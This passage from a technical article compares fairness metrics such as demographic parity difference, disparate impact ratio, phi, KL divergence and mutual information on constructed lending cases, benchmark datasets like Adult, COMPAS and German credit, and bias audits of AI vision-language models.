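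JS does not require this choice. Its maximum is ln 2 (0.693 nats, or 1 bit), which it reaches when one group's labels are all positive and the other's are all negative. AWS's JS page gives this limit, but AWS's table of pre-training metrics wrongly gives JS an unlimited range. Microsoft's toolbox reports the square root of JS, under the name "JS distance", so its figures must be squared before they are compared with AWS's. Like KL, JS has no sign and shrinks roughly with the square of the gap. The loan file's JS of 0.021 is only 3% of the maximum, while its demographic parity difference is 20% of the maximum for that metric.

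### Mutual information between group and label

JS gives the two groups equal weight whatever their sizes. Weighting them by their shares of the rows gives a different quantity, the mutual information between group and label. Each group's distribution is now compared with that of the whole file, P, whose approval rate is the base rate, q = 0.42:

I = (1 − r) KL(P_a‖P) + r KL(P_d‖P) = 0.60 × 0.0130 + 0.40 × 0.0307 = 0.020 nats.

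This is the average amount by which learning an applicant's group reduces uncertainty about the decision. Learning the decision reduces uncertainty about the group by the same amount. Kamishima and colleagues call it the prejudice index when they compute it between the sensitive attribute and a model's predictions. The survey *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) applies the same formula to labels and interprets zero to mean that neither the group nor the label can predict the other.

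Mutual information behaves like phi, not like KL. For small gaps, each group's divergence from the whole file is about (p_g − q)²/[2q(1 − q)], where p_g is that group's label rate. The weighted average of (p_g − q)² is the between-group variance, and dividing this by q(1 − q) gives phi squared, so

I ≈ phi²/2.

On the loan file, phi²/2 is 0.0197 and the exact mutual information is 0.0201. The second lender, where group d makes up 5% of applicants, has the same approval rates and the same KL divergence between the groups' labels, 0.087, but its mutual information is 0.0039. If a report gives "the KL divergence" of a dataset without a formula, the number could be either quantity. Mutual information is also a KL divergence, between the actual table and the table expected if group and label were independent.

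Kamishima and colleagues also define a normalised index, which divides the mutual information by the geometric mean of the two columns' entropies. A column's entropy is its average surprise. The index lies between 0 and 1. For the loan file it is 0.030, so group and label share about 3% of their information.

Kamishima and colleagues' Prejudice Remover trains fairer models by adding the prejudice index as a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. A setting, η, controls the trade-off between accuracy and independence. To compute the penalty, the method estimates each group's rate of positive predictions by averaging the model's predicted probabilities over the group's rows. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on bias mitigation methods, reports that the AIF360 version works only with logistic regression and may not be the implementation that Kamishima and colleagues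 tested on the Adult data.

Žliobaitė advises against mutual information as a measure of discrimination. In her synthetic data, where she controlled the true amount of discrimination, the normalised index understated it in the middle of the range. The index also depended heavily on the balance of groups and labels. In one of her examples, 90% of people belong to the disadvantaged group and 90% of labels are positive. Even if everyone in the advantaged group has a positive label, so that p_a is 1 and p_d is 0.889, the normalised index is only 0.034. Like KL, mutual information also has no sign, so it does not show which group has the higher positive rate.

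These objections matter less for the Prejudice Remover than for an audit. The penalty has to be zero at parity and grow as the predictions move away from it in either direction, and mutual information meets both requirements. An auditor who has to report how large a gap is and which group it disadvantages can't determine either from the index alone.

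## Whether a gap counts for more when the outcome is rare

If a lender approves very few people, the gap between two groups' approval rates can't exceed a few percentage points, even when one group is half as likely as the other to get a loan. The four metrics differ mainly in how large a value they give such a gap.

Suppose a strict lender approves 2% of group a and 1% of group d, and a generous lender approves 50% and 40%. Each has 1,000 applicants from each group. To match group a's rate, the strict lender would have to approve 10 more people from group d, and the generous lender 100 more, so the generous lender has the larger gap by that count. But the strict lender approved only half as many people from group d as from group a, while the generous lender approved 80% as many.

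Than argues for ratios because of pairs like this one, while Žliobaitė advises against them, partly because they vary widely when approvals are rare.

### Four constructed cases

The table below uses two groups of equal size so that phi does not vary with group share. KL is in nats and is measured from group a to group d.

| Approval rates, group a v group d | Difference | Ratio | Phi | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
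| 2% v 1% | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.041 | 0.004 |
| 50% v 40% | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.101 | 0.020 |
| 90% v 80% | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.140 | 0.037 |
| 9% v 1% | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.184 | 0.121 |

For 90% v 80%, for example, the base rate is 0.85, and

phi = 0.10 × 0.5 / √(0.85 × 0.15) = 0.140,

KL = 0.90 ln(0.90/0.80) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.20) = 0.106 − 0.069 = 0.037.

The metrics put the four cases in three different orders.

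| Metric | Cases from largest gap to smallest |
|---|---|
| Difference | 50% v 40% and 90% v 80% (tied), 9% v 1%, 2% v 1% |
| Ratio | 9% v 1%, 2% v 1%, 50% v 40%, 90% v 80% |
| Phi and KL | 9% v 1%, 90% v 80%, 50% v 40%, 2% v 1% |

The four metrics give the same order for only one of the six pairs of cases, with 9% v 1% a larger gap than 2% v 1%.

The metrics order the gaps differently because each scales the difference in its own way. The ratio's shortfall from 1 is the difference multiplied by 1/p_a, which is 50 for 2% v 1% and 2 for 50% v 40%. The difference is ten times as large at 50% v 40%, but the multiplier is 25 times as large at 2% v 1%, so the gap at 2% v 1% is larger by the ratio.

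With equal groups, phi is the difference multiplied by 0.5/√(q(1 − q)). That factor is 4.1 for 2% v 1% and 1.0 for 50% v 40%. The difference for 2% v 1% is only a tenth as large, so phi still ranks it as the smaller gap. The factor grows as rates approach 0% or 100%. It is 1.4 for 90% v 80%, so phi is larger there than for 50% v 40%, even though the difference is the same. The ratio makes 90% v 80% the smaller gap, because its multiplier keeps shrinking as rates rise.

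For small gaps between equal groups, KL is about twice the square of phi, so the two usually rank gaps in the same order. The rankings can differ when group d's rate is close to zero. For example, a gap of 5% v 0.1% has a lower phi (0.155) but a higher KL (0.148) than a gap of 9% v 1%.

### The same cases on a square

A diagram that Feldman and colleagues used in their proof about guessing a person's group also shows where the metrics diverge. It is a square with group d's approval rate along the bottom and group a's up the side, both running from 0 to 1, so each point is a pair of rates. The groups are at parity along the diagonal from bottom left to top right, and group a is ahead at every point above it.

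Points with the same difference lie on a line parallel to the diagonal. The line for a difference of 0.1 passes through both 50% v 40% and 90% v 80%. Points with the same ratio lie on a line through the bottom left corner, so 2% v 1% is on the same line as 50% v 25%. Near that corner, the line for a ratio of 0.8 is so close to the diagonal that a gap of a fraction of a percentage point is enough to cross it. At the top of the square, the two lines are 20 percentage points apart.

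The lines for a difference of 0.1 and a ratio of 0.8 cross once, at 50% v 40%. Below the crossing, a triangle of points fails the four-fifths test but stays within the 0.1 convention, including 2% v 1% and 9% v 1%. Above it, a second triangle passes the four-fifths test but exceeds the 0.1 convention. For example, 90% v 75% has a difference of 0.15 and a ratio of 0.83. Together the triangles cover 9% of the half of the square of possible rates in which group a is ahead.

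The two conventional thresholds would therefore agree on most pairs of rates picked at random. But they often disagree when approvals are rare, because the difference can't exceed 0.1 when group a's rate is below 0.1.

Phi and KL have curved contours. With equal groups, a phi contour is part of an ellipse centred on the middle of the square. It is furthest from the diagonal in the middle and approaches it towards both corners. A phi of 0.14 corresponds to a gap of 14 points when the two rates average 50%, but only 10 points at 90% v 80% or at 20% v 10%. The KL contours also approach the diagonal at both ends.

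The phi and KL contours differ on the left side of the square, where group d has no approvals. The phi contour through 90% v 80% meets that side at 3.8% v 0%. So by phi, a lender that approves 3.8% of group a and no one in group d has the same gap as one that approves 90% of group a and 80% of group d. No KL contour meets the left side above the corner, because KL is infinite there.

### Counting refusals instead of approvals

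A lender that approves 90% of group a and 80% of group d refuses 10% of group a and 20% of group d. Refusal is rare at this lender, but group d's applicants are refused twice as often as group a's.

If the analyst codes refusals as 1 instead of approvals, the difference changes from 0.10 to −0.10 and phi from 0.140 to −0.140, while KL stays at 0.037. The ratio p_d/p_a changes from 0.89, which passes the four-fifths test, to 2.00. Dividing the smaller rate by the larger, to keep the result below 1, gives 0.50, the same ratio as for rates of 1% and 2%.

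| Approval rates | Ratio of approval rates | Ratio of refusal rates |
|---|---|---|
| 2% v 1% | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 50% v 40% | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 90% v 80% | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 9% v 1% | 0.11 | 0.92 |

Each ratio divides the smaller rate by the larger. The gap between approval rates of 90% and 80% is the smallest of the four when the ratio uses approvals, but the largest when it uses refusals (10% v 20%). When both rates are near 50%, it hardly matters which outcome the ratio uses.

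Medical researchers have argued about this choice for decades. M. C. Sheps titled a 1958 article "Shall we count the living or the dead?" Schield, in *Statistical Literacy*, compares infant deaths in 1983 and 1997, and an official could use those records to report either progress or decline. Black infants' death rate rose from 2.0 to 2.4 times that of white infants, while the ratio of their survival rates moved slightly closer to 1, from 0.990 to 0.992. These ratios imply that the difference in death rates shrank from about 1 percentage point to about 0.8.

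Courts sometimes face very high pass rates too. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a US appeals court found enough disparity to support a discrimination claim where selection rates differed by 1%. If the pass rates had been 99% and 98%, the ratio of pass rates would have been 0.99 and the ratio of failure rates 0.50.

An analyst can sometimes choose which outcome to measure by considering who is in the data. Suppose that for every applicant to the generous lender, nine more apply who have no chance of a loan, in both groups alike. The approval rates fall from 50% and 40% to 5% and 4%. The lender treats the original applicants as before, and the ratio of approval rates is still 0.80. But the difference falls from 0.10 to 0.01, phi from 0.101 to 0.024, and KL from 0.020 to 0.001. If approvals are rare because the same large share of each group had no chance of a loan, the approval ratio is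 the only one of the four metrics that those applicants don't affect.

Conversely, if nine people who are certain to get a loan apply for every existing applicant, the approval rates become 95% and 94%. The ratio of refusal rates stays at 0.83, while the ratio of approval rates rises from 0.80 to 0.99. So the approval ratio suits a selection where few succeed and many applicants have no chance, and the refusal ratio suits a routine check that nearly everyone passes. This assumes that the extra applicants are equally common in both groups, which can't be checked from a two-by-two table.

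### Moving a cutoff

A lender often sets its approval rates by choosing a minimum credit score. Suppose scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 in group a and −0.5 in group d. The lender then changes its cutoff while the applicants stay the same.

| Cutoff | Group a passes | Group d passes | Difference | Pass ratio | Failure ratio | Phi | KL |
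|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 6.7% | 0.092 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.145 | 0.050 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 30.9% | 0.191 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.195 | 0.079 |
| −1 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 0.150 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.177 | 0.060 |
| −2 | 97.7% | 93.3% | 0.044 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.107 | 0.021 |

Both ratios again divide the smaller rate by the larger, and phi is calculated for groups of equal size. Lowering the cutoff from 0 to −1 raises the pass ratio from 0.62 to 0.82, which suggests a smaller gap, but lowers the failure ratio from 0.72 to 0.51, which suggests a larger one. The difference, phi and KL are largest near the middle of the table and shrink toward either end.

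James Scanlan, a lawyer who specialises in the use of statistics in litigation, has argued since 1987 that people who study group gaps overlook this pattern. He applied it to lending in Amstat News' *Misunderstanding of Statistics Leads to Misguided Law Enforcement Policies*. In 1994, US agencies that were worried about racial gaps in mortgage rejections announced that they could hold lenders liable for needlessly strict criteria. Relaxing the criteria tended to narrow the relative gap in approvals but widen the relative gap in rejections. According to Scanlan, regulators kept measuring the gap in rejections, so the lenders that responded most to the policy looked the most discriminatory.

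Schield describes a case from the public schools of St. Paul, Minnesota, where the district narrowed the range of behaviour that could lead to suspension and told principals to keep pupils in class when possible. Suspension rates fell for Black and white pupils, but by a larger proportion for white pupils, so the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate rose from 6.2 to 7.6.

Schield also finds a rule that does not depend on normal distributions. If an adverse outcome becomes less common in both groups, the ratio between their rates widens whenever the better-off group's rate falls by the larger percentage, as happened in St. Paul. The rule is arithmetic, so it doesn't show whether the district treated pupils more fairly afterwards.

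Thomas and Hettmansperger (2017), in *Risk ratios and Scanlan's HRX*, proved that the full pattern holds if group d's scores become steadily less common relative to group a's as the score rises. Two normal distributions meet this condition at every score only if they have the same spread. In one of the paper's examples, the scores have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 in group a, and an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.1 in group d. With a cutoff of 2, group d passes at 1.09 times group a's rate because its scores are more spread out. With a cutoff of 0, it passes at only 0.93 times group a's rate, so lowering the cutoff can leave group d relatively worse off on passes.

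The condition still holds well enough in some real data. Thomas and Hettmansperger use the 2014 averages and spreads of SAT reading scores for Black and white students, and assume that each group's scores are normally distributed. If a college lowered its minimum score from 600 to 400, the ratio of Black to white pass rates would rise from 0.20 to 0.68. From the same figures, the Black failure rate would rise from 1.3 to 4.1 times the white rate.

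Thomas and Hettmansperger object to how widely Scanlan applies the pattern. For example, he used it to predict what would happen if the police in Ferguson, Missouri, issued fewer arrest warrants. They answer that officers do not share a single cutoff on a known score, and that no data supported the comparison. The same caution applies to a file of loan labels unless the lender used a score. Even so, an analyst who compares the same lender's files from two years should check whether its overall approval rate changed before attributing a change in the ratio to a change in how the lender treats group d.

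Scanlan also warns that the difference and the odds ratio change with the overall rate, as the table shows. The odds ratio, here group a's passes per failure divided by group d's, ranges from 2.2 to 3.1 across the four cutoffs. He has suggested a measure that would not change, the probit difference. It converts each rate into the position of the cutoff on a normal curve and subtracts one position from the other. It is 0.5 in every row by construction.

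The probit difference puts the four constructed cases in yet another order.

| Approval rates | Probit difference |
|---|---|
| 9% v 1% | 0.99 |
| 90% v 80% | 0.44 |
| 2% v 1% | 0.27 |
| 50% v 40% | 0.25 |

On this scale, the strict and generous lenders have almost the same gap. This result depends on the assumption that both groups' scores follow normal curves with equal spread, and Schield points out that there is no reason to presume this. Scanlan himself acknowledges the measure's limits.

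### Rare answers from AI models

The same conflict appears in recent audits of AI models, which apply the formulas to the models' outputs instead of recorded labels. In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) tested eight models that answer questions about images. They showed each model 1,505 photographs of faces and asked about hiring, law enforcement and healthcare, including whether the person looked suspicious in a public place. For each group, they computed the share of answers that would put the person at a disadvantage.

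| Model and topic | Groups compared | Rates of adverse answers | Gap in points | Higher rate ÷ lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, healthcare | Asian, Black | 0.1%, 0.9% | 0.8 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-VL, hiring | Female, male | 0.3%, 1.4% | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, hiring | Female, male | 0.8%, 3.5% | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| LLaMA-3.2, healthcare | Female, male | 46.2%, 58.0% | 11.8 | 1.3 |

Ranking the rows by difference gives the reverse of ranking them by ratio. With the groups weighted equally, phi and KL put the two extreme rows in the same order as the difference does. Phi is 0.057 for InternVL3 and 0.118 for LLaMA-3.2, and KL, taken from the group with the higher rate, is 0.012 and 0.028 respectively.

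Khazaie and colleagues conclude that a small gap in percentage points does not prove that the risks are similar, and they report both gaps and ratios. The ninefold ratio is less certain than the table suggests. The healthcare rates cover six questions about photographs of 171 Asian and 353 Black people. If each answer counts once, InternVL3's 0.1% rate for Asian people is one adverse answer out of 1,026, and its 0.9% rate for Black people is about 19 out of 2,118. One more adverse answer about an Asian person would have cut the ratio from nine to about four and a half, and the gap from 0.8 to 0.7 points.

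A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 1.2 points for the gap and from about 1.2 to nearly 70 for the ratio. Both intervals are too narrow because they treat six answers about the same face as independent. The data suggest that InternVL3 gives adverse answers more often for Black faces, but how many times more often is very uncertain. Khazaie and colleagues list the lack of confidence intervals as a limitation of their study. Than's floor of 0.01 on the denominator would turn the ninefold ratio into 0.9, which would hide the gap.

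*SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (October 2026) had the same problem. It compared a classifier's predictions before and after a change intended to make the classifier fairer. The reference group for gender had only 69 documents. The ratio between the two gender groups rose from 2.44 to 3.56 after the change, but the second figure had a standard deviation of 0.73 across five training runs. For some categories, the reference group had so few positive predictions that the ratio was extreme or undefined. The study therefore bases its conclusions on differences and reports the ratio only as a secondary check.

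The choice of measure matters much less when rates are near 50%. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) reports that hiring software selected 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic or Latino applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The largest gap, between white and Black applicants, is 5.8 points, with a ratio of 0.90. Both figures are within the usual limits, as is the ratio of rejection rates, 0.88. If the software had selected 7% of white applicants and 1.2% of Black applicants, the gap would still have been 5.8 points, but the ratio would have been 0.17.

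A ratio can also improve for reasons that have little to do with fairness. Narla took a trained model that predicted loan defaults on data from Lending Club, an online lender, and adjusted its decision thresholds for each income group to equalize their rates of positive predictions. Before the adjustment, the model flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.778 times as often as the richest, though the gap was only 2.4 percentage points. Afterwards the ratio was 0.973, close to parity. But the model had predicted default for under 4% of borrowers before the adjustment, and it now did so for about 40% in every income quarter, which was twice the actual default rate.

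In Narla's results for agricultural loans, the rate of predicted defaults for partnerships went from 0.653 to 1.042 times the rate for corporations, which is closer to parity, while the largest gap between any two business types grew from 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points. These two figures partly describe different pairs of business types. By rough arithmetic, partnerships and corporations were less than one point apart both before and after. Their ratio moved close to 1 mainly because predicted defaults rose from about 2% to between 16% and 19%.

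### Counting people or counting chances

The argument for giving a gap more weight when the outcome is rare is based on what each person stands to gain. If a scholarship goes to 2% of one group and 1% of another, members of the second group have half the chance of getting it, and it doesn't help them that 98% of the first group also missed out. Rare outcomes are often the most consequential, such as a top job, a serious diagnosis or a false accusation. An audit that only looks at differences will almost always pass gaps in these outcomes.

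One argument against giving gaps in rare outcomes more weight is that they can affect fewer people. Closing the gap would take 10 more approvals at the strict lender and 100 at the generous one, so an investigator with a fixed budget would find more missing loans at the generous lender. Small counts also make ratios unreliable. InternVL3's ninefold ratio, for example, depends on a single adverse answer. Finally, the ratio gives extra weight only to outcomes that the analyst codes as 1, but someone who thinks rarity matters has no obvious reason to apply that principle to approvals and not to refusals.

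Phi and KL avoid that inconsistency by giving a gap more weight when the outcome is either very rare or very common, but they are harder to interpret. None of the four measures resolves the ethical question of whether having half the other group's chance of a rare outcome is worse than having 80% of its chance of a common one.

One practical response is to publish the two rates along with whatever summary the analyst prefers. Narla reads every ratio alongside the rates behind it. Reporting the difference and the ratio together, as Khazaie and colleagues do, gives the same information in another form, because

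p_a = difference / (1 − ratio).

On the loan file, the formula gives 0.20/0.40 = 0.50, so group d's rate is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30. The formula fails only at parity, where the difference is 0 and the ratio is 1 whatever the rates are, but heavy rounding makes it inaccurate when rates are very low. A reader who also has the group sizes can compute all four metrics, swap the label coding and check whether the counts are large enough to trust.

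Publishing the rates doesn't help someone who has to rank hundreds of files or set a pass mark. But some files can be ranked without choosing a metric. If group a is ahead and the groups' shares of the file stay the same, raising group a's rate or lowering group d's moves all four metrics further from parity. So if one file's two rates both lie between another's, its gap is smaller on every metric. For example, 45% v 42% is a smaller gap than 50% v 40%, and 2% v 1% is smaller than 9% v 1%. Neither the strict lender's rates nor the generous lender's lie between the other's, so ranking those two requires choosing a metric, preferably before computing any of them.

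## The four metrics on the same real datasets

As in the constructed cases, the four metrics rank some gaps differently in the datasets that fairness researchers use most. Vasquez and colleagues published the demographic parity difference, KL divergence and phi coefficient for four labels in three datasets, before training any models on them.

### Income, occupations and tweets

Census Income KDD covers 299,285 people whom the US Census Bureau surveyed in 1994 and 1995, and its label records whether a person earned more than $50,000. FACET is a set of photographs that Meta released for testing vision models. Vasquez and colleagues cropped 50,000 people from these photographs and used two of the occupation labels, "lawman" and "nurse", with people who look masculine as the advantaged group. They chose the labels with the strongest correlations with gender in either direction, so they had already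 used phi, one of the four metrics, to select the labels for the comparison.

The third dataset has 24,802 tweets. A positive label means a tweet contains neither hate speech nor offensive language, and the disadvantaged group is the tweets that a separate model classified as mainly in African-American dialect. If that model's mistakes are unrelated to the label, they mix the two groups and make the gap look smaller than it is.

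The published table omits the ratio, but its numbers are enough to reconstruct it. For the census data, group a's share of the rows minus group d's is −0.042, so r = 0.521. Rearranging the formula for phi gives

√[q(1 − q)] = 0.077 × √(0.521 × 0.479) / 0.159 = 0.242,

so q is 0.062. (The other solution, 0.938, would mean that nearly everyone earned more than $50,000.) Group a's rate is then q + r × 0.077 = 0.103 and group d's is 0.026. In the table below, the label rates and ratios are reconstructed in this way and the other columns are as published, except that phi has the same sign as the difference. The ratio is the smaller rate divided by the larger.

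| Positive label | Group a v group d | Difference | KL | Phi | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | 10.3% v 2.6% | 0.077 | 0.069 | 0.159 | 0.25 |
| Lawman | 11.2% v 5.1% | 0.061 | 0.029 | 0.099 | 0.46 |
| Nurse | 0.9% v 4.6% | −0.037 | 0.023 | −0.121 | 0.19 |
| No harassment | 30.0% v 4.9% | 0.251 | 0.329 | 0.336 | 0.16 |

Published counts support the census figures. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) uses a cleaned version of the file and reports that 13,691 of 136,447 men and 3,711 of 148,109 women had incomes above $50,000. Those rates are 10.0% and 2.5%, and their ratio is also 0.25.

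The reconstruction also reveals a mistake in the units. Vasquez and colleagues print the KL formula with base-2 logarithms, which would give 0.099 for the census data and 0.476 for the tweets, but the values they report, 0.069 and 0.329, match natural logarithms. A reader who took these values to be in bits would underestimate each divergence by about 30%.

All four metrics find the largest gap in the tweets, but they disagree about the rest.

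| Metric | Labels from largest gap to smallest |
|---|---|
| Difference and KL | no harassment, income, lawman, nurse |
| Phi | no harassment, income, nurse, lawman |
| Ratio | no harassment, nurse, income, lawman |

Nurse moves up on phi and the ratio because few people of either gender have that label. Whether KL agrees with the difference depends on the direction in which it is measured. Vasquez and colleagues measure the divergence of group a from group d. In the opposite direction, the divergence is 0.039 for nurse and 0.023 for lawman, so KL gives the same order as phi. Nothing in the data favours one direction over the other.

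### Adult, COMPAS and German credit

Adult, mentioned earlier, COMPAS and German credit also appear often in fairness research. The news organisation ProPublica compiled the COMPAS dataset, which is named after software that US courts use to assess the risk that a defendant will reoffend. German credit labels 1,000 bank customers from the 1970s as good or bad credit risks. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) still uses all three datasets and finds gaps in positive labels between groups in each.

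For Adult, the label rates from Ceccon and colleagues are consistent with the cleaned file of 45,222 rows, which is 32.5% women. For COMPAS, the positive label means no recorded new offence within two years. In the commonly used version of ProPublica's file, which has 5,278 Black and white defendants, 1,281 of 2,103 white defendants and 1,514 of 3,175 Black defendants have that label.

For German credit, Le Quy and colleagues report that 35.2% of 310 women and 27.7% of 690 men were bad risks, as were 42.1% of 190 customers aged 25 or under and 27.2% of 810 older ones. These percentages correspond to 109 women and 191 men, and to 80 younger and 220 older customers. Both pairs add up to the file's 300 bad risks.

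| File and attribute | Group a v group d | Difference | Ratio | Phi | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 31.3% v 11.4% | 0.199 | 0.36 | 0.216 | 0.142 |
| Census KDD, sex | 10.0% v 2.5% | 0.075 | 0.25 | 0.157 | 0.067 |
| Census KDD, race | 6.7% v 3.2% | 0.035 | 0.48 | 0.053 | 0.015 |
| COMPAS, race | 60.9% v 47.7% | 0.132 | 0.78 | 0.130 | 0.035 |
| German credit, age | 72.8% v 57.9% | 0.149 | 0.79 | 0.128 | 0.048 |
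| German credit, sex | 72.3% v 64.8% | 0.075 | 0.90 | 0.075 | 0.013 |

The two Census KDD rows use the cleaned version, and race there means white or non-white.

No two metrics put the six rows in the same order. All four rank the two gaps the same way in eight of the 15 pairs of rows. The sex gaps in Census KDD and German credit both have a demographic parity difference of 0.075, but the disparate impact ratio is 0.25 in Census KDD and 0.90 in German credit, and KL divergence is five times as large in Census KDD.

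The usual cut-offs also conflict. Adult, COMPAS and German credit by age fail both the 0.1 limit on the difference and the four-fifths threshold for the ratio. Both Census KDD rows fail the ratio threshold but pass the difference limit, even though women in that dataset were a quarter as likely as men to have an income above $50,000. German credit by sex passes both, but if the analyst coded bad risks as 1, the smaller rate divided by the larger would be 0.79, which narrowly fails the ratio threshold.

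Adult and Census KDD are the most useful pair because both come from the Census Bureau's Current Population Survey, split income at $50,000 and compare men with women. Adult's gap is more than twice as large as Census KDD's when measured by demographic parity difference, but Census KDD's is larger when measured by disparate impact ratio.

Much of this comes from who is in each file. Adult starts at age 17, while Census KDD includes children from birth, which lowers the rate of high incomes in both groups. The two files also define income differently. The probit difference, Scanlan's measure of how far apart two groups' score curves lie, is 0.72 in Adult and 0.68 in Census KDD. The measure assumes normal curves with equal spread. If incomes fit that assumption, the gap between men and women is nearly the same in both files, and most of the disagreement comes from how common high incomes are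 in each.

Dropping rows with missing values matters less. Researchers often remove 3,620 of the 48,842 rows in the full Adult file for this reason. *Strong statistical parity through fair synthetic data* (2023) gives rates of 30% and 11% for the full file, so the difference is 0.19 and the ratio is 0.37, compared with 0.199 and 0.36 for the cleaned file.

Researchers don't always agree on what a dataset's labels mean or which group is privileged. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* describes the negative label in German credit as a denial of credit, while Le Quy and colleagues describe it as a customer's level of risk. For sex in COMPAS, *Fair Enough* treats men as the privileged group and *Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting* (2023) treats women as privileged, so the same formula gives gaps of opposite sign in the two papers.

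### Moving the income line

The $50,000 threshold in Adult is also a choice. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, estimate that more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness had used the file. They traced the data to a 1994 supplement of the Current Population Survey and rebuilt a slightly larger version, with 49,531 rows and exact incomes in place of the yes-or-no label. The median US income that year was $26,000. The threshold was at the 76th percentile for the whole population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women, so about nine in ten Black people and women in the file have the negative label.

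This makes the labels of those groups unusually easy to predict. A logistic regression model trained on Adult was right for 85% of people overall, 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women, although models often do worse on disadvantaged groups.

Ding and colleagues then varied the income threshold from $6,000 to about $70,000, trained a model at each threshold and measured the gap between groups in positive prediction rates. The gap varied substantially with the threshold, as did the effects of three methods for removing it. Closing the gap reduced accuracy much more near $25,000 than near $50,000. They conclude that in many cases the $50,000 threshold understates the problem.

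These results concern predictions, but the gap in the recorded labels must also vary with the income line, as it did when the lender moved its credit-score cutoff. As a rough calculation, suppose men's and women's incomes in Adult fit normal curves of equal spread on some scale, and the line is lowered until half the men are above it. About 24% of women would then be above it. The difference would rise from 0.199 to 0.264 and KL from 0.142 to 0.163, but the ratio would move from 0.36 to 0.47, closer to parity. An analyst using the ratio would conclude that the $50,000 line overstates the gap.

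Inflation also lowers the real value of the $50,000 threshold. Ding and colleagues built a replacement for Adult from 2018 census data, with 1,664,500 working people and the same threshold. Giving everyone the more common label is correct for 63.1% of them, so about 37% earned more than $50,000, compared with 25% in the cleaned Adult file. A change in any of the four metrics between the two files would combine a change in the gap with a change in what $50,000 was worth.

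### A test with a known answer

Nobody knows the true size of the gap in real data, so real data can't show which metric is right. Žliobaitė tried to get around this with synthetic data. She gave 10,000 simulated people random scores and random groups, so that there was no discrimination. To create 50% discrimination, for example, she picked half of the people at random and reassigned their groups so that the highest scorers among them were in the advantaged group. She then gave positive labels to the top scorers, as many as the setting required. She varied the group sizes and the rate of positive labels, and repeated each setting 100 times.

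The normalised difference recovered the intended level in every setting. The plain difference followed the trend, but it depended heavily on how balanced the groups and labels were, as did mutual information and the ratios.

She did not test phi or KL, but their values can be calculated from her construction. The table gives the expected scores for 50% discrimination.

| Positive labels | Group d's share | Normalised difference | Difference | Ratio | Phi | KL |
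|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.549 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.070 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.051 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.983 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.056 | 0.94 | 0.056 | 0.020 |

None of the four metrics is stable across the datasets. The disparate impact ratio ranges from 0.09 to 0.94, and KL divergence varies by a factor of nearly 50. Phi varies a little less than the demographic parity difference, since it is 0.17 where the difference is 0.10.

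However, the normalised difference was almost certain to pass this test, because Žliobaitė defines full discrimination as a queue with the whole advantaged group in front, and the normalised difference takes its maximum from the same queue. At a level of 50%, half the people are in such a queue and the rest are in random order, so the expected gap is exactly half the maximum. The experiment shows that the other metrics don't measure discrimination in her sense, but it gives no independent reason to adopt that sense. The ratio would have done better under a definition based on the relative chances of the two groups.

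### Which cases an investigator would see

The choice of metric matters most when someone has to decide what to look at first. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2012) tested this on the German credit file in *A Study of Top-K Measures for Discrimination Discovery*. They made a separate table for each of many narrow contexts, such as people who wanted a loan for a new car, and compared a protected group, such as older people or foreign workers, with everyone else in that context. They then ranked the contexts by several measures and kept the top 1,000 for each measure, assuming that an investigator has time for only a limited number.

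Their measures include the demographic parity difference, the disparate impact ratio of approvals, and the ratio of denials (the protected group's denial rate divided by the other group's), but not phi or KL. For each pair of measures, they recorded what an investigator would lose by ranking with one when the other was the right one.

| Ranked by | Right measure | Cut-off for the right top 1,000 | Worst context missed | Mildest context included |
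|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | Approval ratio | 0.746 | 0.632 | 0.790 |
| Approval ratio | Difference | 0.199 | 0.242 | 0.127 |
| Denial ratio | Approval ratio | 0.746 | 0.429 | 0.892 |
| Approval ratio | Denial ratio | 2.10 | 7.77 | 1.24 |

The last three columns are in the units of the right measure. The difference and the approval ratio are tolerable substitutes for each other, and their lists were one of the two pairs that overlapped most. The lists for the approval ratio and the denial ratio overlapped least. An investigator who ranked by the approval ratio would miss a context where the bank denied the protected group nearly eight times as often as other applicants.

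Pedreschi and colleagues note that US courts mainly use the approval ratio, while the EU's Court of Justice has given more weight to the denial ratio, so investigators following the two legal traditions would examine different cases. Even when two lists shared contexts, they often ranked them differently. Comparing the protected group with everyone in the context, instead of with the unprotected group, left very little overlap between the lists.

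This is one small file, and the results depend on how the contexts were chosen. The main analysis required each context to contain at least 20 protected people the bank had denied. When Pedreschi and colleagues lowered the minimum, the lists they checked agreed less.

### Thirty metrics, ten clusters

*Fair Enough* reaches a more reassuring conclusion. The study computed 30 metrics from the AIF360 toolkit, 26 for models and four for datasets, on seven files, including Adult, COMPAS and German credit. It ran five-fold cross-validation five times on each file, with new random splits each time, which gave 25 values of each metric per file. It then used rank correlations to group the metrics that rose and fell together.

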